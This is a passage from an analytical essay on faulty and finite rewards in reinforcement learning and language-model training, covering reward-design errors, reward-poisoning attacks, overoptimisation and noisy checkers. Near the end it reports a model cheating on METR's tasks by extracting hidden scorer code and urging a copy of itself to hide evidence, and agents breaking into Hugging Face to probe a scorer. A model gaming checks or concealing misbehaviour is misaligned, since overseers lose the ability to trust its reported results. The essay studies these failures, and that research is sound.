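The game takes place on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, in which the agent is not hungry. A designer sets four numbers, as in the two attempts below.

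| Reward for each step | Hungry and thirsty | Only hungry | Only thirsty | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Participant 23 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Participant 25 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 |

Participant 25 made an order error by ranking "only hungry" above "only thirsty". The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever.

Participant 23's reward leads to the correct behaviour when food and water are close together but not when they are in opposite corners. A rough calculation without discounting shows why. If the food is 3 steps from the water, a trip to eat gains about 3.5 compared with staying at the water, and loses about 1.5 because the agent is thirsty on the way back. At 9 steps, the agent often becomes thirsty before it reaches the food, so the trip gains only about 1.8 and loses about 3.4, and the agent stays at the water.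 Lowering the reward for "only hungry" from 0.5 to 0.1 would change the gain to about 3.3 and the loss to about 0.9, and the agent would then make the trip in both layouts.

Of the 30 rewards, 25 worked in the easiest layouts, but only 14 worked in every layout. Booth and colleagues trace most of the failures to how participants chose their numbers. 83 per cent of participants rated how good each situation was, as if the agent would be in it once, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. Nearly all participants added rewards for intermediate steps, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone.

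The participants also tended to fit the reward to the algorithm they were using. Among the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Participant 20 first tried −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1, and then submitted −5, 15, 5 and 100, which has similar proportions but is about 100 times larger. With DDQN, a variant of the Atari-playing DQN, the total score over training dropped from about 138,000 to about 1,000. The larger scale may not be the only cause, since the proportions also changed a little.

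In a separate experiment without participants, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by the true score the agents earned during training. The rankings for γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relationship. Changing the algorithm usually had a similar effect. For two of the four algorithms, the best of 107 rewards was the true score itself. The rankings use scores from the whole of training, so they reflect how fast an agent learned as well as how it finally behaved.

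All these results come from a single small game. But some published driving rewards rank a crash above staying parked, which suggests that experts make such mistakes in longer projects too.

### The smallest change that alters behaviour

Security researchers measure how sensitive an agent's behaviour is to its reward. In reward poisoning, an attacker changes the rewards so that the agent adopts a policy the attacker has chosen. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an attacker who looks for the reward function closest to the original under which the chosen policy is the only optimal one.

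In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) calculated such changes for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. The table gives the square root of the sum of squares for the original rewards, then for the changes.

| Task | Original rewards | Change | Change as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a different route through a grid | 21.61 | 2.64 | 12% |
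| Go to a more distant goal | 11.09 | 0.38 | 3% |
| Drive a simulated vehicle to a different place | 112.94 | 0.73 | 0.6% |

The vehicle's data contained 400 rewards, and the typical change to each was about 0.04. The agent fits a formula to all the rewards before it plans, so many small, coordinated changes can shift the formula enough to change the vehicle's destination.

Ma and colleagues also prove limits on how large the changes have to be. Let Δ be the largest gap in value, across all states, between the best action and the attacker's chosen action, plus a small safety margin. The largest change to any single reward has to be at least (1 − γ)Δ/2 and never needs to exceed (1 + γ)Δ/2. With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 10, these limits are 0.05 and about 10. The lower limit is the regret bound solved for the size of the error, since smaller errors can't make up the difference in value.

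These changes are worst cases. Accidental errors of the same overall size would rarely fall into the pattern that an attacker needs.

Limits on rewards can prevent an attacker from teaching an agent a chosen policy. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example with two rooms and two steps. Staying in the first room earns 0.25 per step, and staying in the second earns 0.6. The attacker wants the agent always to stay where it is, but can't change the rewards for staying and must keep all others between 0 and 1. Starting in the first room, an agent that stays twice earns 0.5. If it moves and then stays, it earns at least 0.6, even if the attacker reduces the reward for moving to 0. A penalty of 0.2 for moving would make staying the better choice, but the limits rule it out. The same limits also prevent a designer from using a large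 penalty.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends this to tasks in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of features. It gives a test for whether an attacker can make the agent follow a chosen policy with little total change to the rewards. If so, the total change grows more slowly than the number of episodes, because the agent soon follows the chosen policy and the attacker has little left to change. Otherwise, the attacker has to keep changing rewards at a steady rate.

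Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on simplified models of three control tasks: a running robot, a car on a hill and a pendulum. In models that the test classed as vulnerable, 97 to 100 per cent of attacks made the agent adopt the attacker's chosen policy. In those it classed as robust, 88 to 93 per cent of attacks failed. The researchers caution that the result for a simplified model may not hold for the original task. Different simplified models of the same task could fall into different classes.

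### Changing a single penalty

The studies of drones and simulated crowds found that an intermediate penalty worked best. Two studies from 2026 report results for penalties at the extremes. In *RLVP* (2026), training with a penalty and no reward for completing the task reduced success to zero in every run, while agents trained without the penalty continued to make progress. The training failed because an agent that can only lose points does best by avoiding any action that could incur a penalty. *RLVP* recommends keeping the reward for success and giving credit for the correct alternative to each penalised action.

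At the other extreme, *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a very small penalty. Two language-model agents trained for 100 steps with identical settings, except that the penalty weight was zero for one and 1/40 of the success reward for the other. Both behaved the same at first, but the agent with the penalty soon repeated itself less and explored much more of its surroundings. A penalty can therefore be useful when it is a small fraction of the main reward. The comparison covered only two weights, so it doesn't show at what point the penalty would become too large.

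### From small agents to larger ones

In the tasks of Karwowski and colleagues, the planning algorithm already finds the proxy's best policy, so a more capable agent could not exploit the proxy further. But more capable agents often have more options in practice. The finer control in the traffic simulation and the bug in Riverraid both gave agents new ways to score well on the proxy. A simulated test covers only the options in the simulation, which may be far fewer than a larger agent would have in the world.

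The abrupt changes that Pan and colleagues found also make it risky to predict a larger agent's behaviour from a smaller one's. A designer who had tested only the smaller agents in the traffic task would have seen cars merging normally. In Riverraid, the true reward improved as agents became more capable, so the experiments don't support a general rule that larger agents do worse on a flawed reward.

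The failure rates also do not carry over to larger agents. The 19.3 per cent figure depends on the random rewards and tasks that the researchers chose. The 53 per cent of experts' rewards that failed in at least one layout is closer to real practice, but comes from one game.

Most of these experiments test errors in rewards of ordinary size, not the use of a large finite number in place of an infinite one. Karwowski and colleagues used random rewards between −5 and 1, and Booth and colleagues used 5,196 rewards with values between −1 and 1. A more direct test of a large finite substitute would keep all other rewards fixed, raise one penalty from 10 to 1,000,000, and measure how much risk the trained agent accepts at each value.

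## What do wrong rewards do to language models?

Rewards for language models come from two main sources. One is a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of answers. The other is an automatic check, such as running a program against tests or comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. A check usually gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Training with these checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

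Neither method normally produces a huge reward. A pass-or-fail check can't give more than 1, and the reward-model scores that Kwa and colleagues examined roughly followed a bell curve. Leaving out infinite values therefore matters less here than ranking outcomes in the wrong order.

### A reward with its sign reversed

Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, accidentally trained a model on a reversed reward after a change to the code flipped the reward's sign. They wanted the model to continue stories in a positive and happy way. People picked the best of four continuations, a reward model learned from their choices, and a KL penalty kept the text close to ordinary language.

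A reversed reward alone would probably have led to gibberish. But the bug also reversed the KL penalty, so the model still wrote natural language while seeking the lowest-rated content. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the training run and noticed only after it had finished. They suggest letting any labeller stop a run that is going wrong.

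A formula in the same paper helps to explain why the result was so extreme. If a continuation has original probability ρ and reward r, and β is the strength of the KL penalty, the best policy gives it a probability proportional to

ρ × e^(r/β).

The table applies this to three kinds of continuation, with made-up numbers and β = 0.5.

| Continuation | Reward | Original probability | After correct training | After training with the sign reversed |
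|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 1 | 30% | 76% | 0.2% |
| Neutral | 0 | 69.9% | 24% | 3% |
| Explicit | −5 | 0.1% | Almost 0 | 97% |

If explicit text had a reward of −1 instead of −5, reversing the sign of the reward would raise its probability to only about 1 per cent. A large penalty for the worst outcome therefore makes a sign error more dangerous, because the error makes that outcome the most rewarding by a wide margin.

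### Optimising a reward model too far

Most reward models score ordinary answers roughly correctly but become less accurate as training moves the language model towards unusual ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-N, and scored the results with the gold model.

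Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. For best-of-N, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d(α − βd).

α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how soon errors in the proxy overtake the gains. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the formula gives the following scores.

| Answers to choose from (N) | KL divergence | Gold score |
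|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to N = 60,000. For reinforcement learning they replaced βd with β log d, which makes the fall after the peak more gradual. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance.

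Random noise that follows a bell curve can't explain the fall on its own. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise both follow bell curves. If the noise has half the variance of the gold scores, an answer that scores 3 points above average on the proxy is, on average, 2 points above average on the gold model, and the other point is noise. Answers with higher proxy scores are therefore still better on average, but by less than the difference in their proxy scores. Gao and colleagues conclude that some other kind of error must be present. It could be noise with a different distribution, such as the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier, or a systematic mistake that optimisation exploits.

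They also compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Both models reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, by contrast, larger networks exploited the proxy more. Two sizes of language model are too few to establish a general rule.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these judgements with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem.

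### How much optimisation can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the gold score depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Two things then limit the improvement over the original model:

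- A policy that stays within a KL divergence of K can't select very strongly for good answers.
- M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and only a share p of these is relevant to a given prompt. Even the best of the relevant answers is only so far above average.

Together these give

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

With σ = 1, p = 1 per cent and 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 8.7 and the gain is at most about 4.2. Ten times as many comparisons raise this limit to only 4.7. With the original 300,000 comparisons, allowing a KL divergence much above 8.7 cannot raise the limit and risks over-optimising the proxy.

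Aouad and colleagues tested this kind of scaling with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of the logarithm accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results.

The same law holds when the labels contain random mistakes. In their model, mistakes are more common when two answers are close in quality. If the noise is as large as σ, an answer that is one standard deviation better wins a comparison only 73 per cent of the time. Their proof reduces the effect of these mistakes by comparing each answer in a set with every other and scoring it by its share of wins. With 5,000 comparisons, the set can contain 100 answers, each compared with the other 99, so many of the mistakes average out. Noise reduces the gain when there is little data, but its effect on this limit disappears as the data grow.

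People's labels can be very noisy too. When two of Ziegler and colleagues' labellers picked the happiest of four continuations, they agreed only 38 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Some of the disagreement was probably a matter of taste. Training still worked with 5,000 labels, and 10,000 or 20,000 gave similar results.

Averaging can't remove a mistake that most labellers share. Aouad and colleagues treat the answers' true rewards as independent, so their theory leaves out the related possibility that a reward model overrates a whole family of similar answers.

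### Why a more accurate reward model may train a worse policy

Engineers often judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of responses that it ranks correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure the distances between scores, which also affect training when a KL penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point.

Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and are equally likely at first. Two reward models score them differently, and the formula from the sign-flip example, with β = 1, gives the policy each would produce.

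| Reward model | Scores | Pairs ranked correctly | Average true reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0.01, 0.02 | 3 of 3 | 1.01 |
| B | 0.5, 0, 3 | 2 of 3 | 1.81 |

Model A ranks the answers correctly, but the differences between its rewards are too small to outweigh the KL penalty, so the policy hardly changes from its starting average of 1. Model B misranks the two worse answers but scores the best one much higher. Here the error in size does more harm than the error in order. Rescaling rewards, as GRPO does, would remove much of A's disadvantage.

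Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whether that loss came from a larger network or from more data. Their results weakly supported this. Validation loss, unlike accuracy, depends on how much higher the model scores one answer than another.

### Random mistakes in automatic checks

An automatic check can reject right answers, for example because of unusual notation, and accept wrong ones that its tests don't catch. Suppose it rejects right answers with probability a and accepts wrong ones with probability b. A right answer then earns 1 − a on average and a wrong one earns b, so the right answer leads by

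J = 1 − a − b.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models how the proportions of different kinds of answer change during training. In its model, right answers become more common when J is above 0, and wrong answers become more common when J is below 0. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors reproduced this boundary, including on problems held back from training.

| Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J | Training favours | Answers of each kind needed to detect the difference |
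|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.8 | Right answers | 2 |
| 30% | 20% | 0.5 | Right answers | 6 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.05 | Right answers | About 800 |
| 60% | 45% | −0.05 | Wrong answers | About 800 |

The last column gives the number of answers needed for the difference to reach twice its standard error. On average, the noisy reward is b plus J times the true reward, so with one answer per problem and a positive J, the order of policies stays the same. Random mistakes therefore mostly slow learning down, and they change what the model learns only once J reaches zero.

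If the designer knows a and b, replacing each reward with (reward − b)/J restores the original averages. With a = 30 per cent and b = 20 per cent, a pass counts as 1.6 and a fail as −0.4. On average, a right answer earns 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two corrections for checkers' mistakes. Both improved training, whether the errors were artificial or came from real checkers, and one was more stable when errors were common. They also used an appeals mechanism to estimate during training how often the checker rejected right answers.

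### Training on random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a language model seemed to learn a great deal from a reward that ignores the answer, although such a reward has J = 0 and by this reasoning the model should have learned nothing. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several different rewards. The table shows how its score changed on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, of which it solved 49.4 per cent before training.

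| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Randomly rewarding one answer in 1,000 gave similar gains to randomly rewarding half of them, but at a different speed. Rewarding none had no effect. But random rewards and rewards for wrong answers almost never improved models from the Llama and OLMo families, and some of those models got worse.

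Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to clipping, which in this case means GRPO's limit on each update, not a limit on the rewards. Suppose the limit blocks further training on a word once its probability has changed by 20 per cent in the direction of the update. A word with a probability of 90 per cent can't rise by 20 per cent, because that would take it to 108 per cent, so the limit never blocks its increases but does block large decreases. Random rewards would otherwise push probabilities up and down equally, so with clipping they favour whatever the model already tends to write.

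One such tendency in Qwen2.5-Math is to reason by writing program code, without running it. Before training, the model did this in 65 per cent of its answers, and was right in 60.9 per cent of those answers and 28 per cent of the others. After training, it wrote code more than 90 per cent of the time. The increase in code can't account for the whole gain in score. If the model had always written code with unchanged accuracy, its score would have risen by 11.5 points to 60.9 per cent, but the actual gain was 21.4 points.

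The baseline may explain part of the difference. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the starting scores in this and similar papers. They argue that a model said to reason better after training should at least outscore the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt. Shao and colleagues themselves report that the model is very sensitive to its prompt, and that even an irrelevant prompt can sometimes give it a high initial score. Training with a random reward might therefore produce some of the improvement that a better prompt would produce without training.

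Another possibility is that the model had seen the test problems before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that such training activates memorised answers, and identifies parts of the network it considers responsible. However, it counts any question the model gets wrong before training and right afterwards as one that leaked into the earlier data, which would include any question the model had newly learned to solve.

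*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) puts more weight on the learning process, arguing that clipping combined with random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, instead of giving it useful information. The paper also argues that its training questions don't overlap with the data used to build Qwen2.5-Math. This explanation is compatible with memorisation, since pushing the model towards what it already tends to write could also push it towards answers it has memorised.

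The best evidence that correct rewards still matter comes from newer problems. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, random and wrong-answer rewards each raised the score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct ones. On AIME 2025, whose questions are more recent than the knowledge cutoff of every model in the study, correct rewards did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Random rewards can therefore raise a benchmark score by bringing out what a model already knows, but these results give little reason to think they can replace correct rewards for new problems.

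### Mistakes that a model can find

The calculation with J assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. Suppose instead that 1 wrong answer in 100 uses a shortcut that always passes, and that the others never pass. If the check also rejects 10 per cent of right answers, J is 0.89, which is much better than for any check in the table. But the shortcut earns 1 every time, while a right answer earns 0.9 on average, so the best policy under this reward is to always use the shortcut.

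The harm may take a long time to appear. In a simplified version of the model in *Rate or Fate?*, the odds of one kind of answer against another change at a rate equal to the difference in their rewards. If 30 per cent of answers are right at the start, training proceeds as follows.

| Training time (arbitrary units) | Answers that pass the check | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 30% |
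| 5 | 88% | 94% |
| 38 | 95% | 49% |
| 60 | 99% | 10% |

At first, right answers replace ordinary wrong ones, which earn nothing. The shortcut earns only 0.1 more than a right answer, so it spreads slowly, and the model would look excellent if tested at time 5. The number of right answers then falls even though the pass rate keeps rising. A check that accepted 20 per cent of wrong answers at random would never cause this, because no kind of wrong answer would earn more than a right one.

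Human labels can have the same kind of flaw. Ziegler and colleagues also trained models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers preferred one model's summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time on the posts and 84 per cent of the time on the articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy, and 98 per cent of the sentences in its news summaries came word for word from the original. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that labellers could work quickly by mainly checking for copied text, since copied sentences are usually true. The reward was partly right, because copying made the summaries more accurate (29 out of 30 in a sample of the news summaries, against 6 out of 30 before training). However, it favoured copying rather than the quality the researchers wanted.

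Language models have exploited automatic scoring in tests after training as well as during training. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

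| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The choice of scoring rule changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20. The middle estimate is so uncertain because leaving out the attempts removes all the data for several of the longest informative tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and notes that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

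The model was not trained on these scores, so they don't show that a faulty reward caused the cheating. But if a developer trained a model on the same tasks and counted every pass as a success, the reward would reinforce cheating, because cheating would receive as much reward as an honest solution, and more than an honest attempt on a task too hard to solve honestly.

METR also reports that the model tended to conceal misbehaviour. In incidents that OpenAI described to METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. The same model therefore both cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but we can't conclude from this that one led to the other. To establish that, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without an exploitable reward and compare their behaviour in other settings.

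A larger case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cyber-security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than stealing answers. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. The investigation covered the agents' behaviour during the evaluation, but not how training had produced it.

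Impossible tasks would also distort a training reward. Honest work on such a task always gets 0, so a cheat that passes even once in 100 attempts has a higher average reward. With GRPO, a single pass in a group of eight gets the same score of 2.65 however rarely the cheat works. A designer could give a reward of 0.5 for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, but would need a reliable way to tell impossible tasks from hard ones. If the check accepted every such report, the model would get a higher average reward by reporting that a task was impossible whenever it had less than an even chance of solving it.

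### A priority rule that reverses the order

An order error can also come from the formula that combines several scores into one reward. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to write research proposals. Another model scores each proposal 0 or 1 on each of nine criteria. Five criteria are primary, such as feasibility and a sound method, and four are secondary, such as writing and length. The paper calls its reward lexicographic and says that the primary criteria must come first.

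Under the printed formula, if a proposal meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number of all criteria it meets. The table compares this formula with a simple alternative that gives 5 points for each primary criterion met and 1 for each secondary one.

| Primary criteria met | Secondary criteria met | Printed formula | 5 points per primary criterion |
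|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 29 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 14 |

Under the printed formula, a proposal that fails two primary criteria can earn 7, while one that meets all nine criteria earns 5. Fixing one of the two faults reduces the reward from 7 to 4. The secondary criteria also stop counting once a proposal meets four primary ones, although under a lexicographic rule they should still break ties.

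The trained model improved anyway. After one round of feedback, its proposals met an average of 3.2 primary criteria, compared with 2.7 for the untrained model. Its first drafts met about 1.5. When a draft meets fewer than four primary criteria, the formula gives a point for every criterion it meets, so most improvements to a weak draft still raise the reward. The error would matter more for a better model, whose drafts would come close to the threshold more often. The code used in training may also differ from the printed formula.

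*EvoIdeator* attributes the model's weak results on length to the priority given to the primary criteria. The printed formula doesn't fit this explanation well, because length counts as much as any primary criterion until a proposal meets four of them.

The alternative in the last column always ranks a proposal that meets more primary criteria above one that meets fewer. The secondary criteria can add at most 4 points and the number of primary criteria met changes in steps of 1, so by the earlier rule W > B/δ, any weight above 4 is enough. This guarantees the ranking of finished proposals, but a policy that meets slightly fewer primary criteria on average could still earn a higher average reward by meeting more secondary ones. Preventing that would require a larger weight.

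## Does general intelligence depend on an exactly correct reward?

The model that wrote research proposals improved even though its reward formula, as printed, ranked some bad proposals above good ones. So a faulty reward doesn't always stop an agent from gaining abilities. Alexander still concludes that rewards limited to real numbers will probably prevent agents from reaching general intelligence. His conclusion is about agents' abilities, not whether they would do what their designers want.

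### From the task to the training method

Alexander reasons in three steps:

- An AGI should have no trouble understanding a task with infinitely valuable outcomes, and at least attempting it, even if it does badly.
- Traditional reinforcement learning uses real numbers as rewards, and real numbers cannot express the values in such a task.
- Traditional reinforcement learning will therefore probably not lead to AGI.

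Even if the second step is right, the conclusion also depends on the assumption that an agent can attempt only tasks that its training rewards could have expressed. Alexander doesn't argue for this separately, and it seems false for agents that learn general skills. Suppose a developer trains a program to write formal proofs, with a reward of 1 for each proof that a checker accepts and 0 for any other. A user then asks it for the strongest theory that it can prove consistent. The program can attempt this task even though no reward in its training was larger than 1. For example, it can add to Peano arithmetic the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, then start on a proof that the new theory is consistent.

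The need for an exact reward also depends on when the agent stops learning. *Two notions of a goal* points out that people keep learning as they act, while an agent with a training cut-off stops learning before deployment and afterwards only chooses actions. It receives a new task as an instruction, so nobody has to turn the task's value into a reward.

Alexander's argument is stronger for an agent that keeps learning from its current task's rewards. In the button example, an agent that receives a million for each paid press will eventually switch to red. But it has attempted the task by then, and Alexander's first step doesn't require it to do well. He could answer that the agent attempted a different task with finite payments, because rewards define the task for a reinforcement learning agent. That reading makes the conclusion nearly true by definition, and the conclusion no longer applies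 to an agent that can read instructions.

Alexander's discussion of the surreal numbers raises another difficulty. Mathematicians label the levels of these numbers with ordinals, which continue counting past infinity. He argues that no single computable agent can understand every computable ordinal, so for any AGI there are tasks whose rewards it cannot comprehend. If so, an agent can fail to understand some tasks with infinite values and still be an AGI. The first step then holds only for some of these tasks, and Alexander would have to say which. For example, an agent might understand the surgeon's two levels of priority but not the values in the example about theories.

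He doesn't claim that a larger number system would be enough to produce AGI. He mentions, for example, that the usual theory also restricts probabilities to real numbers, which may be another obstacle.

### Would collecting pebbles be enough?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, take nearly the opposite view. They suggest that maximising a reward in a rich environment is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as perception, language and social skill. The reward hypothesis holds that rewards can express every goal, whereas Silver and colleagues claim that pursuing a single goal could produce general intelligence.

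"Reward is enough" suggests that the emergence of intelligence "may be quite robust to the nature of the reward signal", because the natural world makes even a trivial reward hard to maximise. In one of its examples, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent may have to recognise pebbles, find beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help and perhaps found a company. A kitchen robot would likewise need to see and move whether its reward measured cleanliness, healthy eating or praise from its user. The paper's best existing example is AlphaZero, which learned Go from a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 until the end of the game. It learned openings, tactics and endgames without a separate reward for any of them.

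If Silver and colleagues are right, general intelligence doesn't need an exactly correct reward, since an agent could develop it by maximizing a reward for collecting pebbles, which is hardly any designer's true goal. But a constant reward gives the agent nothing to learn, and a reward that the agent can get without a particular ability won't produce that ability. Suppose the pebble counter registers the same pebble each time the agent lifts it. The agent could then score 3,600 an hour by lifting one pebble every second, and would never need to learn about tides. An order error can therefore limit an agent's abilities if it makes the reward easier to get without a skill than with it. A reward of 1,000 per pebble instead of 1 would not have this effect, at least for an agent that learns well at any reward scale.

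Silver and colleagues present their view as a conjecture. They give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the argument circular. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and reward measures success at achieving them, then saying that maximising reward produces intelligence explains little. This is a fair criticism of the definitions, but the claim about pebbles is a prediction that researchers could test by training agents on several simple rewards in the same rich environment and comparing their abilities. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects more broadly that maximising reward doesn't explain many of the activities on Silver and colleagues' list, including perception, language and imitation.

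*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) objects to the use of a single number as the reward. An agent with several aims then has to combine them into one reward, usually as a weighted sum, and some good compromises never get the highest total, whatever the weights.

| Way of working | Speed | Care | Weighted sum, with weight w on speed | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
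| Rush | 10 | 0 | 10w | 0 |
| Creep | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) | 0 |
| Balance | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Whatever the weight, either rushing or creeping scores at least 5, so the robot never chooses balance, even though a designer who wants neither aim neglected would. But the last column is also a single number, and if the robot receives it as a reward at the end of each job, it chooses balance. The example therefore counts against weighted sums, but not against single rewards in general. No single number can represent a lexicographic order, however, and Vamplew and colleagues agree with Alexander about this.

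Their other technical argument is that separate scores help a robot adapt when its goal changes. A robot that receives only the total can't tell whether a score of 10 came from speed or from care, so it has to learn again if the designer's priorities change. A robot that receives both scores can learn about each from the start and adapt almost at once.

Neither argument proves that a single reward can't lead to general intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues concede that knowledge, learning and imitation don't require several rewards, and that an agent with one reward might develop others internally. Evolution similarly selects for reproductive success alone, but it produced animals with separate drives for food, water and company. Vamplew and colleagues reply with an argument about efficiency. They say a program would have to change its own internal structure to do the same, so it is more practical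 for designers to build in several rewards.

Evolution also counts against Alexander's inference. An animal has a finite number of descendants, and selection on that number produced people who can understand the blue button. The comparison is loose because evolution is not a reinforcement learning algorithm, but it suggests that a finite measure of success need not limit what the resulting minds can understand.

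Vamplew and colleagues make a stronger argument about behaviour. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. An agent able to found a company for the sake of pebbles could do a lot of damage to get more of them. A reward for pebbles might therefore be good enough to produce general intelligence and still be a terrible goal for an intelligent agent.

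### What progress so far can show

Finite and faulty rewards have not stopped progress so far. Developers train language models partly on reward models that lose accuracy under optimisation and on checks that sometimes accept wrong answers. METR still roughly estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at many hours, even when it counted every cheating attempt as a failure.

This is only weak evidence against Alexander. Software tasks have finite values, so success at them doesn't show what happens in tasks that call for infinite ones. Language models also learn from large amounts of text before they receive any reward, and this may account for much of their ability. Silver and colleagues argue that learning from human data may limit a system to behaviour that people already know, so they too would not treat such a model as a test of reward alone. Alexander doesn't count learning from human preferences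 as traditional reinforcement learning.

A more direct test would be to find a capable agent that can't understand a strict priority, then check whether rewards from a larger number system solve the problem. If the agent could already explain the priority and follow it on request, Alexander's inference would be much weaker, whatever numbers were used to train the agent.

### One missing value

An agent may be highly capable and still pursue something its designer would hate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that even an almost complete account of human values could lead to a worthless future. In one of his examples, a powerful agent with every human value except a dislike of boredom might repeat one excellent experience forever.

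This is consistent with the earlier regret bound, by which a small error in the reward causes little regret, because a small omission from the description used to write the rewards can cause a large error in the rewards themselves. Leaving out one sentence about variety may move the reward for endless repetition from near the bottom of the scale to near the top. The largest error, ε, is then almost as large as it can be, so the bound gives no guarantee about the regret.

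The harm from an omission also depends on how values combine. Suppose an agent divides 100 units of resources among ten things that people value equally, so the best division is 10 units each. If the values add up, let the total value be the sum of the square roots of the ten amounts. If all ten things are essential, let the total value be the tenth root of the product of the amounts, which is zero if any amount is zero.

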